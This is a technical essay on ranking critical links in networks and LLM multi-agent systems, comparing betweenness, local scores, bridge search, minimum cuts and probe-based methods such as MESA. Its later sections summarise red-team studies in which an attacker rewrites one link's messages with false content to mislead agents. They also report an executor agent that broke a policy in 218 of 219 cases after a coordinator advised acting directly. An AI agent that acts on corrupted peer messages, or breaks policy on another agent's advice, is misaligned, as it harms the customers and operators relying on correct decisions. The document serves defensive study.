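A score that uses only a link's two ends and r more agents on each side can give a bridge the same value as a link that is not a bridge. For a link on a ring, the score uses at most 2r + 2 agents. A ring with at least 2r + 3 links has as many agents as links, so at least one agent is left out, and the agents the score uses form a chain with the link in the middle. A link in the middle of a long chain has the same surroundings, so it must get the same score, even though it is a bridge and the link on the ring is not.

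If the ring has one link fewer, all its agents and the link that closes it are visible, so a formula could tell the two cases apart, although not every formula does. A score limited to one step can't detect a ring of five or more links, and a score limited to two steps can't detect a ring of seven or more. Adding link 8–9 to the nine-agent example didn't change the one-step scores of 4–5 because it completed a ring of exactly five links, 4–1–9–8–5–4.

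The resulting error can grow with the size of the system. Suppose a team of 100 agents is attached to each end of the chain, outside the area that the middle link's local score covers. The score is the same whether or not a second route outside that area connects the teams, but cutting the link separates them only if there is no such route.

Looking further from each link raises the limit but doesn't remove it, and each extra step requires more information from other agents. If the whole map is available, checking for bridges separately is easier and takes roughly one pass over the links. The operator can then use a local score for the remaining links.

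### How much a win over betweenness proves

None of these studies compared second-order neighbourhood or subgraph overlap with recalculated betweenness. In the Internet network, one-pass betweenness left 93% of the largest component after 1% of the cuts, while recalculated betweenness left 68%. A local score could therefore comfortably beat one-pass betweenness and still fall well short of recalculated betweenness.

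On the scale-free model, Holme and colleagues found that both one-pass rankings fragmented the network slightly more than recalculated betweenness, measured by the size of the largest component, until about 40% of the links were gone. But recalculated betweenness is still the harder benchmark for an operator who is cutting links or planning for several failures.

Recalculated betweenness isn't a perfect benchmark either. Finding the most damaging order of removal is NP-hard, as *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) points out, so no known method solves it efficiently for every large network. Recalculated betweenness picks one link at a time and can miss two links whose removal does little damage separately but a lot together, so a local score that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong.

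Large differences in the first few cuts can also have little effect on R. In the Internet network, degree product left almost 100% of the largest component after 1% of the cuts, against 68% for recalculated betweenness. Those cuts make up only 1% of the average, so this gap can change R by at most 0.32 × 0.01, or about 0.003.

Bellingeri and colleagues therefore also compared rankings after removing 5%, 10% and 15% of the links. One-pass betweenness had the lowest R on all six networks, but it shrank the largest component most on three of them at 5%, five at 10% and four at 15%. In a network of friendships among university staff, the most effective ranking at all three points was a local score that multiplies together measures of how tightly knit the contacts are at each end of a link.

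The results for subgraph overlap have the same limitation. Yu, Fu and colleagues report that on eight of nine networks, removing links in order of subgraph overlap shrank the largest component to 20% of the nodes faster than using any of their other five scores. By that point the network has already broken up, so an operator who wants to protect ten links learns little about whether the ten highest-scoring links are the right ones.

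### Checking a local score on one network

An operator doesn't have to rely on averages from other networks. If a full map is available, even temporarily, the operator can test a local score directly:

1. Set k to the link budget and choose the measure of damage.
2. Rank all the links by the local score and by betweenness.
3. Count how many links the two top-k lists share. Two random lists would share k²/L on average, so with a budget of ten and 100 links, one shared link is no better than chance.
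4. Remove the local top k from a copy of the graph and measure the damage. Then do the same on fresh copies with the top k from one-pass betweenness, the top k from recalculated betweenness, and several random sets of k links.
5. If links tie at the cut-off, try several orders and note the worst result as well as the average.
6. Repeat with slightly smaller and larger budgets, and on graphs from other runs.

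If nobody can map the live system, the next best choice is to map a test deployment with the same design. The results apply to the live system only if it has similar groups and detours, and a long ring that exists only there would go unnoticed.

It helps to compare both the lists of top-ranked links and the damage caused by removing those links. Two lists may have few links in common even though removing either set does equal damage, for example if each contains a different link from the same chain. Two lists may also share nine links out of ten and differ on the only one whose removal splits the system.

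An illustrative system has 17 agents and 29 two-way links, which gives 136 pairs of agents. In its core, four planning agents are each linked to all four working agents, which makes 16 links among eight agents. The other nine agents form three teams of three, A, B and C, and the members of each team are all linked to each other. Each team's lead agent also has one link to the core, each to a different working agent. An ordinary member of team A is linked to an ordinary member of team B.

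Only C's link to the core is a bridge. If A loses its link to the core, it can still reach the core through B. That detour and A's direct link form a ring of seven links, just long enough that a score limited to two steps can't detect the detour.

C's link has a betweenness of 42, and A's and B's links have 33 each. No other link scores above 15.2. Subgraph overlap, where a lower score means a more critical link, picks the same three links but in the wrong order, with 1/12 for A's and B's links and 1/11 for C's. The table also includes topological overlap with ties broken by degree product, the combination that worked in the nine-agent example.

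| Link budget | Pairs still connected: betweenness | Subgraph overlap | Topological overlap, then degree product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 of 136 | 136 of 136 | 136 of 136 |
| 2 | 94 of 136 | 70 of 136 | 136 of 136 |
| 3 | 46 of 136 | 46 of 136 | 136 of 136 |

With a budget of one, subgraph overlap picks A's or B's link, and no agent loses contact. With a budget of two, the lists share one link, but subgraph overlap does more damage than betweenness. It cuts both A's and B's links, which separates six agents from the other 11. Betweenness cuts C's link and one of the other two, which separates only C. Recalculating the scores after the first cut doesn't help, since A's or B's link still has the highest score. With a budget of three, the lists are identical.

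Topological overlap with degree product fails at every budget. No planning agent shares a contact with a working agent, so the links in the core have an overlap of 0, and they have higher degree products than the links to the teams. The three top-ranked links are all in the core, where each agent has at least four links and removing any three links disconnects no one.

For this system, subgraph overlap would be a reasonable substitute for betweenness if the budget is three. If the budget is one, the operator would need betweenness or a separate check for bridges.

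## Approximating betweenness, and other global rankings

An operator has other options besides a fast local score and full betweenness. Some methods estimate betweenness from a sample of paths or count only short paths. Others solve a narrower problem, such as finding which links are bridges, in much less time than full betweenness takes.

### Estimating betweenness from a sample

Exact betweenness requires a search from every agent. A simple shortcut is to search from a few randomly chosen agents, called pivots, and scale up the totals. With k pivots, this takes k × L steps instead of N × L, but links near a pivot get inflated scores. If agent 9 is the only pivot in the nine-agent example, the estimates are 36 for 1–9, 22.5 for 1–4 and 18 for 4–5, while the true scores are 8, 10 and 20. Using more pivots reduces the error, and *Degree-Mass Message Passing for Betweenness Ranking in Directed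 and Undirected Networks* (2026) mentions a correction that rescales each pivot's contribution.

Sampling paths makes it easier to guarantee a given accuracy. Borassi and Natale (2016), in *KADABRA is an ADaptive Algorithm for Betweenness via Random Approximation*, describe the basic method. The computer picks two agents at random, picks one of the shortest paths between them at random, and repeats. The share of sampled paths that use a link is an estimate of its betweenness divided by the number of pairs. They work with nodes but note that the method adapts easily to links, for which the formula becomes

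paths needed = ln(2L/δ) ÷ (2λ²)

where λ is the largest acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance that any link's error exceeds it. For 50,000 links, an error of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, this gives ln(2,000,000) ÷ 0.0002, or about 72,500 paths.

Whether that saves time depends on how the computer finds each path. An ordinary search from one end can examine all 50,000 links, so 72,500 searches could take 3.6 × 10⁹ steps, seven times as many as exact betweenness for 10,000 agents. Borassi and Natale search from both ends and stop when the searches meet. On many realistic networks, this takes roughly the square root of L steps per path, or about 220 here, for a total of 1.6 × 10⁷. That is about a thirtieth of the steps needed for exact betweenness. Reducing the error to 0.001 requires 100 times as many paths, which makes the exact calculation faster again.

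An error of 0.01 is also too large to put ordinary links in order. If the average distance between agents is four links, each of the 50,000 links lies on an average of only 4/50,000 = 0.008% of the paths. The sample can still identify a bridge that cuts off a tenth of the agents, because that bridge carries 18% of the paths. Sampling makes no sense for small systems. Guaranteeing the right order for links 1–4 and 1–9 in the nine-agent example would take about 4,100 sampled paths, although the system has only 36 pairs of agents.

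Borassi and Natale point out that sampling until the ranking looks stable can invalidate the guarantee, because the decision to stop depends on the same random paths as the estimates. Their algorithm corrects for this, and it samples more only where scores are too close to separate. On networks of about 10,000 nodes, it was on average more than 100 times faster than earlier methods. Pellegrina and Vandin (2021), in *SILVAN*, reduced the number of samples further by setting tighter error limits for nodes whose estimates vary little. All these methods save computing time, but whoever runs them still needs access to the whole graph, because the searches can lead anywhere in it.

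### Counting only short paths

Ego-network betweenness applies the usual formula to only a node, its contacts and the links among them. The natural version for a link uses both ends and all their contacts. In the nine-agent example, link 4–5 ranks first with a score of 16, while links 1–4 and 1–9 tie at 4.

Results on small networks were encouraging. Everett and Borgatti (2005), in *Ego network betweenness*, showed that there is no theoretical link between a node's ego-network score and its full betweenness, but found a high correlation in simulations. An (2024) also found a high correlation in almost all the networks in the study.

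However, a high correlation over all nodes is weak evidence that the two rankings agree at the top of the list. Pantazopoulos, Karaliopoulos and Stavrakakis compared the two rankings on maps of Internet providers' networks in *On the Local Approximations of Node Centrality in Internet Router-Level Topologies*. The table shows the share of the ten highest-ranked routers that the two rankings had in common on six of these maps.

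| Provider | Routers | Rank correlation, one step | Shared top ten, one step | Shared top ten, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exodus | 353 | 0.91 | 10% | 60% |
| TeleDanmark | 1,240 | 0.96 | 30% | 70% |
| LDComNet | 6,598 | 0.97 | 40% | 50% |
| AT&T | 9,418 | 1.00 | 0% | 10% |
| Cogent | 14,413 | 0.96 | 40% | 90% |
| UUNet | 18,281 | 0.98 | 0% | 90% |

On the AT&T map, the two measures correlated almost perfectly, but their top-ten lists had no routers in common. Pantazopoulos and colleagues attribute the high correlations mainly to low-ranked routers. A router with a single link, for instance, scores zero under both measures. Counting the top-ranked links that two lists share, as in the earlier check, is therefore a safer test than a correlation.

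Range-limited betweenness uses the full graph but counts only pairs of agents up to a fixed number of links apart. With a range of four, a link's score depends only on agents within three steps of its ends, so it is still a local score. In the 17-agent system, where C's link to the core is a bridge and A's and B's links back each other up, the scores change with the range as follows:

| Longest path counted | C's link | A's and B's links |
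|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 each |
| 3 | 18 | 19 each |
| 4 | 26 | 25 each |
| 5 | 34 | 29 each |
| 6 (all paths) | 42 | 33 each |

A range of four is enough to rank the bridge first. It is also the shortest range at which the score can cover the whole ring of seven links that connects A and B to the core.

In large networks, a good approximation of the betweenness ranking can require only paths much shorter than the longest shortest path. Ercsey-Ravasz, Lichtenwalter and colleagues (2011), in *Range-limited Centrality Measures in Complex Networks*, tested this on phone contacts among 5.6 million people, where the longest shortest path had 26 links. Computing full betweenness took five days on 562 processor cores. Counting only paths of up to five links put the top four people in the right order and found 90% of the top ten and 75% of the top 100. The ranking changes little as longer paths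 are added because two people's wider surroundings differ less than their immediate ones, so each extra step multiplies their scores by similar amounts. These figures are for nodes, but the same argument applies to links.

Networks without shortcuts need a much longer range. Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues scattered 5,000 points over a square and linked those that were close together. The longest shortest path had 195 links, and the set of high-betweenness nodes running through the network was clear only at a range of about 45. Pantazopoulos and colleagues found a similar problem with ego networks on square grids, where the one-step rank correlation fell from 0.92 with 25 nodes to 0.24 with 2,500. The same problem would arise in a long chain of agents.

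A short range saves a lot of time only if each search leaves out most of the agents. In a system of 10,000 agents with ten links each, a range of two takes about 10⁷ steps and a range of three about 10⁸, compared with 5 × 10⁸ for full betweenness. At a range of four, each search reaches most of the agents.

The limited score is sometimes more accurate than full betweenness. If agents pass messages one link per round and the system stops after three rounds, no message can travel more than three links. Full betweenness still counts longer paths, which a range limit of three excludes.

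### Finding every bridge

A depth-first search finds all the bridges in about N + L steps. From each agent, it moves to an unvisited contact if there is one and otherwise backs up. It numbers the agents in the order it first visits them. For each link it crosses to a new agent, it also records the lowest number among the agents first reached through that link and their direct contacts, ignoring the link itself. If that number is higher than the number of the agent on the near side, no other path connects the two sides, so the link is a bridge.

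In the nine-agent example, suppose the search starts at agent 1 and always chooses the unvisited contact with the lowest label. It visits agents 1 to 8 in order, backs up to agent 1, and then visits agent 9, so each agent's visit number matches its label.

| Link crossed | Agents beyond it | Lowest number they can reach | Bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 to 8 | 1 | No |
| 2–3 | 3 to 8 | 1 | No |
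| 3–4 | 4 to 8 | 1 | No |
| 4–5 | 5 to 8 | 5 | Yes |
| 5–6 | 6 to 8 | 5 | No |
| 6–7 | 7 and 8 | 5 | No |
| 7–8 | 8 | 5 | No |
| 1–9 | 9 | 9 | Yes |

The search never crosses the other six links to reach a new agent. Each closes a loop, so none is a bridge. If the operator adds link 8–9, the search continues from agent 8 to agent 9, which has a link back to agent 1. Every entry in the third column becomes 1, and no bridges remain.

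The second column also gives the size of the group beyond each bridge, which is enough to calculate the bridge's exact betweenness. For 10,000 agents and 50,000 links, the search takes about 60,000 steps, or less than a thousandth of a second at the speed assumed earlier. The search works only on two-way links, so one-way links require a different algorithm.

Spanning centrality turns the yes-or-no answer into a score. *Accelerating Spanning-Centrality Approximation with Sampling-Aware Vectorized Random Walks* (2024) defines it as the share of a network's spanning trees that contain the link. The score is 1 only for a bridge. In the nine-agent example, 4–5 and 1–9 score 1 and the other links score 0.5. Adding a link 8–9 lowers the score of 4–5 to 0.75. Spanning centrality measures how hard a link is to replace but not how many agents depend on it, and calculating it exactly takes a lot of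 computation.

### Minimum cuts

A bridge search misses links that back each other up, such as 4–5 and the extra link 3–6, even though losing both splits the system. A minimum cut is the smallest set of links whose removal leaves no path between two groups of agents that the operator has named. The standard method has three steps:

1. Find a path from one group to the other.
2. Look for another path that shares no links with the earlier ones, rerouting those if necessary, and repeat until there are no more.
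3. Note which agents the last, unsuccessful search reached. The links leading out of that set are the minimum cut, and there are as many of them as there were paths.

Between agents 1 and 8, the search finds the paths 1–4–5–8 and 1–3–6–8. A third search reaches only agents 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, so the cut consists of the links 4–5 and 3–6.

Betweenness can give parallel links surprisingly low scores. If the operator adds a third link between the groups, 2–7, the three links share 20 points and score 6.67 each. The dead-end link 1–9 still scores 8 and now ranks first. With a budget of three links, ranking by betweenness selects 1–9 and two of the parallel links, even with recalculation, so the remaining parallel link keeps the groups connected. A minimum cut between agents 1 to 4 and agents 5 to 8 consists of all three parallel links, and removing them separates the groups.

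The solution depends on which groups the operator names. If the operator names only agents 1 and 8, cutting agent 8's own three links is an equally small solution. But operators of agent systems often know which groups they care about, such as the agents that read messages from outside and the one that issues refunds. The method also handles one-way links, because the searches can follow the arrows. Finding a cut of c links takes about (c + 1) × L steps, or 200,000 for three links out of 50,000.

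### Rankings built to break networks

Some newer rankings are designed to find the links that do the most damage when removed together. Peng, Fan and colleagues (2023) introduced one, edge collective influence, in *Unveiling Explosive Vulnerability of Networks through Edge Collective Behavior*. Its usual form gives each link a value z, which is one less than the number of other links that touch it. A link's score is its z times the sum of the z values of the links that touch it. In the nine-agent example, link 4–5 has a z of 5 and the links touching it have z values that sum to 25, so it scores 125. Link 1–4 is close behind with 115. Link 1–9 has the lowest score, 26, although it is a bridge.

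The algorithm removes the highest-scoring link, recalculates and repeats. This mostly breaks loops, so the network stays connected for a long time and then suddenly breaks into pieces. An improved version puts back links that lie inside small fragments, and another changes the order of removal so that the network breaks up sooner. On a power grid, the improved versions reduced the largest component to 1% of the nodes by removing 13% of the links. On all four real networks tested, they needed fewer removals than betweenness or bridgeness. As with the tests of subgraph overlap, however, such a low target is little help in judging the first few links on the list.

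Early damage can also be hard to see because paths can lengthen while every node stays connected. In *Slow poisoning and destruction of networks*, Banerjee, Sinha and Roy (2018) ranked links by how close they are to all other links, recalculating after each removal. On the European and US power grids, removing links by betweenness lengthened the longest shortest path more at first, but removing them by closeness eventually lengthened it more, without disconnecting any node. Banerjee and colleagues note that the closeness score is of little use in very small networks, where nearly all links are close together.

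In August 2026, Cirigliano and colleagues proposed non-backtracking centrality, which is based on walks that never go straight back along the link they have just used. In a network with several connected loops, each additional step multiplies the number of these walks by a nearly constant factor, Λ. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the non-backtracking matrix, which records whether one step can follow another. The proof defines robustness as Λ. If links fail at random, the largest component of a large network breaks up by the time about 1 − 1/Λ of them have failed, so a higher Λ means a more robust network.

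The score of a link between agents i and j is

h = ℓ(i→j) × r(i→j) + ℓ(j→i) × r(j→i)

where r(i→j) reflects how many long walks begin with the step from i to j, and ℓ(i→j) how many end with it. The values are scaled so that the scores of all links add up to 1.

Cirigliano and colleagues say that removing the link with the highest score reduces robustness more than removing any other single link. They prove this only to leading order, by showing that Λ falls by about Λ × h, assuming that the removal leaves ℓ and r unchanged for the rest of the network. Their numerical checks on four networks matched the formula well, except close to the point of collapse. In the nine-agent example, Λ is 2.28 and 4–5 has the highest score, 0.095. The formula predicts a drop of 0.22, and the actual drop is 0.28. The approximation is rough for such a small system, but 4–5 is still the right choice.

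None of this proves that the score is better than betweenness at disconnecting agents. Λ measures how well a network withstands random failures, not how many pairs can communicate after a particular cut. Link 1–9 scores 0, and once 4–5 is gone, the ranking next cuts a link inside a group of four, which disconnects nobody. Recalculated betweenness cuts 1–9 instead. On large random networks with an average degree of 4, the new ranking leaves the largest component nearly untouched until about 51% of the links are gone, so Cirigliano and colleagues warn that someone who monitors only its size would see no sign of the coming collapse.

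Only links in the 2-core, the part of the network left after repeatedly removing dead ends, can score above zero, so all links in a chain, hub or tree tie at zero. Links in a ring or full mesh also tie, as they do under betweenness. The score therefore can't rank the links in any of the five common agent layouts.

### The methods compared

Costs are approximate numbers of steps for N agents and L links.

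| Method | What it must see | Cost | What it finds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgraph overlap | Two steps around each link | L × average degree squared | Links between groups with few short detours | Long detours |
| Exact betweenness | Whole graph | N × L per pass | Links on many shortest paths | Several parallel links |
| Sampled betweenness | Whole graph | Number of paths × cost of each search | The few links with very high betweenness | Ordering ordinary links; small systems |
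| Ego-network betweenness | One or two steps around each link | Low unless some agents have many links | Links that join local groups | Often gets the top of the list wrong |
| Range-limited betweenness | One step less than the range | Rises quickly with the range | Links on many short paths | Long chains and grids |
| Bridge search | Whole graph | N + L | Every bridge and how many agents it cuts off | Links with any backup |
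| Spanning centrality | Whole graph | High, but can be estimated | Links that are hard to replace | Ignores how many agents are affected |
| Minimum cut | Whole graph and two named groups | (Links in the cut + 1) × L | The smallest set of links separating the groups | Doesn't rank the links; depends on the groups named |
| Edge collective influence | Whole graph for the improved versions | L × log L for the basic version, removing links in batches | Sets of links that break up large networks | Dead-end bridges; ranks middle links first in a tree |
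| Non-backtracking centrality | Whole graph | More than N² for a full sequence of removals | Links that support many loops | All five common agent layouts |

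## Testing what agents do with the messages

All the rankings compared so far use only the graph, so they can't show whether an agent would act on a false message. Finding that out requires running the system. MESA, the link-ranking method from Li and colleagues, combines six features of the graph with two experiments on each link. It estimates which links would do the most harm if an attacker corrupted their messages, without needing any record of past attacks.

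### Six features of the graph

In the table, N is the number of agents.

| Feature | Calculation | Effect on estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Edge betweenness | Sum of the shares of shortest paths that use the link | Raises it |
| Detour length | 1 − 1/(number of links in the shortest detour), or 1 if there is no detour | Raises it |
| Bridge | 1 if there is no detour, otherwise 0 | Raises it |
| Busier end | Degree of the better-connected end ÷ (N − 1) | Lowers it |
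| Sender's outgoing links | Their number ÷ (N − 1) | Lowers it |
| Receiver's incoming links | Their number ÷ (N − 1) | Lowers it |

A detour of two links scores 0.5 and a detour of four links scores 0.75. A link counts as a bridge here if the sender has no other route to the receiver along the arrows, so every link in a one-way ring is a bridge.

The first three features have high values when information has few other routes. The last three lower the score because an agent with many contacts has more chances to compare their messages.

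### Two probes on clean tasks

The probes are experiments on clean tasks, meaning tasks with no attack. The first probe removes a link and measures how much the share of correctly solved tasks falls. The second keeps the link but replaces its messages with filler that fits the sender's role but contains no information.

Removing a message can have a different effect from replacing it with a neutral one. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) compared the two in teams of four agents, where a coordinator advised an executor that chose a single action. The executor completed 96.5% of ordinary tasks with the real advice, 65.9% with a neutral message in the same format, and 55.9% with no message.

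The same messages could also do harm. Zhu repeated each task with one fact changed, such as a missing approval, so that acting directly would break a policy. The executor broke it in 21.4% of cases with the real advice, 5.0% with the neutral message and 1.0% with no message. In a follow-up, nearly all the violations came after the coordinator had recommended acting directly. The executor broke the policy in 218 of the 219 cases with that recommendation, but in only 21 when a neutral message replaced it.

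This supports the idea behind the probes, since the executor relied on the link for ordinary work and also followed bad advice sent over it. But the probes measure only the effect of losing a message, and a false message can be worse than a missing one. In another set of Zhu's tasks, the executor needed a colleague to tell it where to look something up. It finished safely in 88.7% of cases with the right directions, 14.6% with none, and one of 240 with the wrong ones.

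Li and colleagues considered three more features and rejected them. One was meant to measure whether the receiver could find the same information elsewhere, but it mostly reflected how many other messages the receiver had. The other two, which measured how much the receiver's reply changed and how close the receiver was to the final decision, added little or nothing to the ranking.

### Averaging the ranks

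The features have different units, so MESA ranks the links on each one. The link with the lowest value gets 0, the one with the highest gets 1, and tied links get the average of their positions. The bridge feature keeps its values of 0 and 1. MESA then subtracts the rank from 1 for the three features that lower risk, and averages all eight results with equal weight.

Suppose an intake agent passes a customer's request to a database agent and to a supervisor. The database agent sends the order record to the supervisor, who decides on the refund and tells a writer agent to write the reply. The operator judges only the supervisor's decision. Removing each link, in the order of the table below, lowers accuracy by 20, 40, 10 and 0 percentage points. Blanking the link's messages instead lowers it by 30, 50, 10 and 0. These drops are invented for illustration, but the graph features follow from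 the layout.

| Rank after adjusting for direction | Intake to database | Database to supervisor | Intake to supervisor | Supervisor to writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge betweenness | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Detour length | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Bridge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Busier end | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Sender's outgoing links | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Receiver's incoming links | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
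| Removal probe | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Blanking probe | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| **Average of the six graph features** | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| **Average of all eight** | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.58 |

The graph features rank the link to the writer first, although nothing sent over it can change the decision. The probes move the link that carries the order record to the top. The link to the writer still scores close to the others, because equal weights give the graph features three quarters of the score.

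### The experiment

Li and colleagues tested MESA in three domains:

| Domain | Tasks | What each agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 20 refund, exchange and warranty cases | Only the records its role needs |
| Software engineering | 50 programming problems | The full specification |
| Debate | 55 maths and 20 common-sense questions | The full question |

The study used eight graph shapes. Five were the chain, ring, hub, hierarchy and mesh described at the start. The others were a hybrid with six agents and 14 one-way links, and two random graphs with seven agents and 20 or 22 links. The agents ran on five open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The whole study took about 240,000 runs.

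The experiment measured the harm each link could do by running every task once without interference and then once for each link, with a language model rewriting that link's messages. The rewritten messages were relevant but wrong, and they all pushed towards the same wrong outcome. The other agents ran normally, so they could ignore the false information, pass it on or exaggerate it.

The attack success rate is the share of otherwise correct tasks that went wrong under attack. In customer service, the average rate ranged from about 35% in the chain to 10% in the mesh. In debate, it was at most about 7%. The debating agents could check a message against the question, but a supervisor in customer service often had only one source for a fact.

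### How many attacks the top links covered

The coverage results come from a smaller part of the study, with three models and five shapes, leaving out the mesh and the random graphs. Coverage is the share of all successful attacks that entered through the chosen links. Li and colleagues split the tasks into two sets and used the probe results from one to predict the attacks in the other, then swapped them. These are the customer-service results:

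| How the links were chosen | Coverage with a 10% link budget | Coverage with a 20% link budget |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| Six graph features | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| MESA, with all eight features | 33.9% | 42.9% |

With a 10% budget, the best possible choice would have covered 39.6%. Nobody could make that choice in advance, because it uses the attack results. It also benefits from luck. If ten successful attacks landed at random on ten equally risky links, some link would get three or more of them about 60% of the time. The gap between MESA and the best choice an operator could make is therefore probably smaller than these figures suggest.

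Random choice covers more than 10% of attacks because an operator can't protect a fraction of a link. Li and colleagues rounded the budget up:

| Shape | Links | Chosen with a 10% budget | Chosen with a 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | 1 (25%) | 1 (25%) |
| Ring | 5 | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) |
| Hub | 8 | 1 (12.5%) | 2 (25%) |
| Hierarchy | 10 | 1 (10%) | 2 (20%) |
| Hybrid | 14 | 2 (14.3%) | 3 (21.4%) |
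| Average share | | 16.4% | 22.3% |

By this calculation, random choice should cover about 16.4% and 22.3% of attacks, close to the reported figures. Choosing by graph features covered 16.9% with the smaller budget, barely more than chance.

One reason is that the six features, like betweenness alone, don't distinguish between the links in some of these shapes. If every link is in use, all the links in the one-way ring tie on all six features. In the hub, links to and from the centre differ only in the sender's outgoing links and the receiver's incoming links, and these two differences cancel out exactly. Any advantage MESA has over chance in the ring and the hub must therefore come from the probes.

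Li and colleagues also fitted weights to the attack results on some shapes and tested them on others. They measured coverage averaged over all budgets, where random choice would score about 0.5. The fitted weights scored 0.473 with graph features alone, 0.641 with the probes alone and 0.630 with both. MESA's equal weights scored 0.650. The graph features seem to add very little once an operator has the probe results.

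One probe may be enough. With a 20% budget, adding the removal probe to the graph features raised coverage by 14.3 percentage points, and adding the blanking probe raised it by 19.4. The full score, which uses both probes, raised it by 18.0.

The probes don't save work compared with testing the attack itself. For one task in a hub with eight links, the two probes take 16 runs, while corrupting each link once takes eight, plus the work of rewriting the messages. But the probes don't require anyone to design an attack, and their ranking doesn't depend on one particular lie. An operator who knows which wrong outcome to worry about, such as an undeserved refund, could corrupt the links directly and skip the prediction.

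### Other tests of the ranking

MESA's ranking also helped to choose several links to attack at once. Across all five models and eight shapes in customer service, Li and colleagues corrupted either the top-ranked links, random links or the bottom-ranked links:

| Links corrupted | Top-ranked | Random | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 35% | 26% |
| 3 | 46% | 39% | 28% |
| 5 | 47% | 50% | 42% |

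Li and colleagues explain the last row by noting that two of the shapes have five links or fewer, so every method attacks all the links in those shapes. That would shrink the difference, but it doesn't explain why random links did slightly better.

The ranking carried over to different software. Li and colleagues rebuilt the customer-service system in LangGraph, a widely used framework for agent workflows, and measured attack success again. The rank correlation with MESA's original scores was 0.71 for one model and 0.86 for another. This is good evidence that the scores don't depend on the details of one program, although the roles, tasks and graphs stayed the same.

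MESA's advantage almost vanished in software engineering, where it covered only 1.2 percentage points more attacks than random choice with either budget. Every agent had the specification, so an agent that received a false message also had a correct source to check it against. The best choice of links in hindsight still did much better than MESA. Some links may have been riskier for reasons the probes missed, or the hindsight ranking may have benefited from luck again.

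The random graphs were also difficult. They had no bridges, so at least two links had to fail before any agent lost contact with the rest. The rank correlation between MESA's scores and attack success averaged 0.19, compared with 0.13 for the graph features alone. Only one of the five models had a correlation clearly above zero.

These results don't settle whether a local score can replace betweenness. The published coverage results don't compare betweenness alone with local features alone. The graph-only score combines betweenness with three features based on degree, so one of the four could work well even though the combined score did poorly. The systems were also too small for a fair test. No graph had more than seven agents, and in a hub, a score based on everything within two steps of a link already uses the whole graph.

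### Why busy ends can lower the risk

MESA lowers a link's score if the agents at its ends have many contacts, while degree product raises it. Both can be right because they predict different kinds of damage. A link between two well-connected agents may carry traffic for many others, so losing it can lengthen many paths. But a well-connected receiver may also get several accounts of the same fact. If one of five messages is false, the receiver may detect it by comparing it with the other four.

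More contacts help only if they provide independent information. A supervisor with five incoming links is no safer if only the database agent knows the purchase date, or if all five senders copied it from the same source.

The harm also depends on whether the attacker controls a link or an agent. MESA's tests corrupt one link, so a sender with five outgoing links still sends true messages on the other four. If an attacker controls the sender, all five messages can be false, and the harm spreads further when the sender has more contacts. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026) found this pattern in simulations of dangerous content spreading between communities. Agents that bridged two communities had a much larger effect than randomly chosen agents, but about the same effect as other agents with equally many contacts.

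The difference between the chain and the mesh is consistent with MESA's assumption, but it is a difference between whole systems, not between links within one system. An operator could test the assumption by corrupting a few links whose receivers have several sources and a few whose receivers have only one.

### Predicting which links to keep

*Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used similar experiments to find links that a system can do without. Its method, E2-Explainer, removes one link at a time and then trains a small neural network to predict the results for new graphs.

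For each link, they ran the system five times with the link and five times without it. The main measure was the drop in the share of correct answers. The second was the rise in semantic entropy, which is zero when all five answers mean the same thing and highest when all five differ. They counted only harmful changes:

utility = 0.8 × drop in accuracy + 0.2 × rise in entropy ÷ ln 5

If all five answers are correct with the link, but without it only three are correct and the other two share the same wrong answer, then removing the link lowers accuracy by 0.4 and raises entropy by 0.67. The link's utility is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.67/1.61 = 0.40.

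Repeating the runs matters because an agent's behavior can vary from run to run. When Zhu reran 192 cases with identical prompts, the executor changed its action in 14. An operator who tests each link with a single run could mistake such a change for the effect of removing the link.

Li, He and colleagues did this for 40 questions from each of six benchmarks in maths, general knowledge and programming. The predictor learned from the question, the graph, the agents' roles and the share of links and agents to remove. It could then choose links in a new graph without more probes.

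The predictor was trained on graphs from G-Designer, which designs a communication graph for each question. When the predictor removed 25% of links and 20% of agents from such graphs, average accuracy rose from 89.6% to 90.7%, and the system used 25.1% fewer tokens. Without retraining, the predictor also reduced token use by 20.1% to 25.6% on graphs from three other design programs, and accuracy rose by about half a percentage point.

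Most of the savings came from removing agents. When the predictor removed links but kept every agent, the results for G-Designer were:

| Links removed | Average accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 0% |
| 25% | 90.1% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 89.8% | 2.2% |
| 75% | 90.1% | 5.3% |

If removing three quarters of the links doesn't reduce accuracy, few of them were critical for these tasks. A single agent that answered each question several times and took the most common answer scored 88.8%, so communication could add little. The results therefore provide little evidence about customer-service systems in which agents hold different records. The study also didn't corrupt any messages or compare its choice of links with edge betweenness.

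The reported savings leave out the runs needed for the probes. With ten runs per link, a graph with six links, like those in the study's worked examples, takes 60 runs for each question, or 2,400 for 40 questions. Reusing the five runs of the intact system for every link would reduce the total to 1,400. The probes are worthwhile if the predictor then handles many thousands of questions, but not for an operator who wants to rank the links of one small system once.

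### What one-at-a-time probes miss

Testing links one at a time can underrate those that back each other up, as betweenness can. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with three agents that all produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one agent leaves the score unchanged, so each appears worthless, but removing all three loses all 14 points.

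A low score here may be correct for an operator worried about a single corrupted link, because the backup reduces the risk. But it can seriously mislead an operator who wants to remove links. After removing one, the operator should probe the remaining links again, just as betweenness needs recalculating after a cut.

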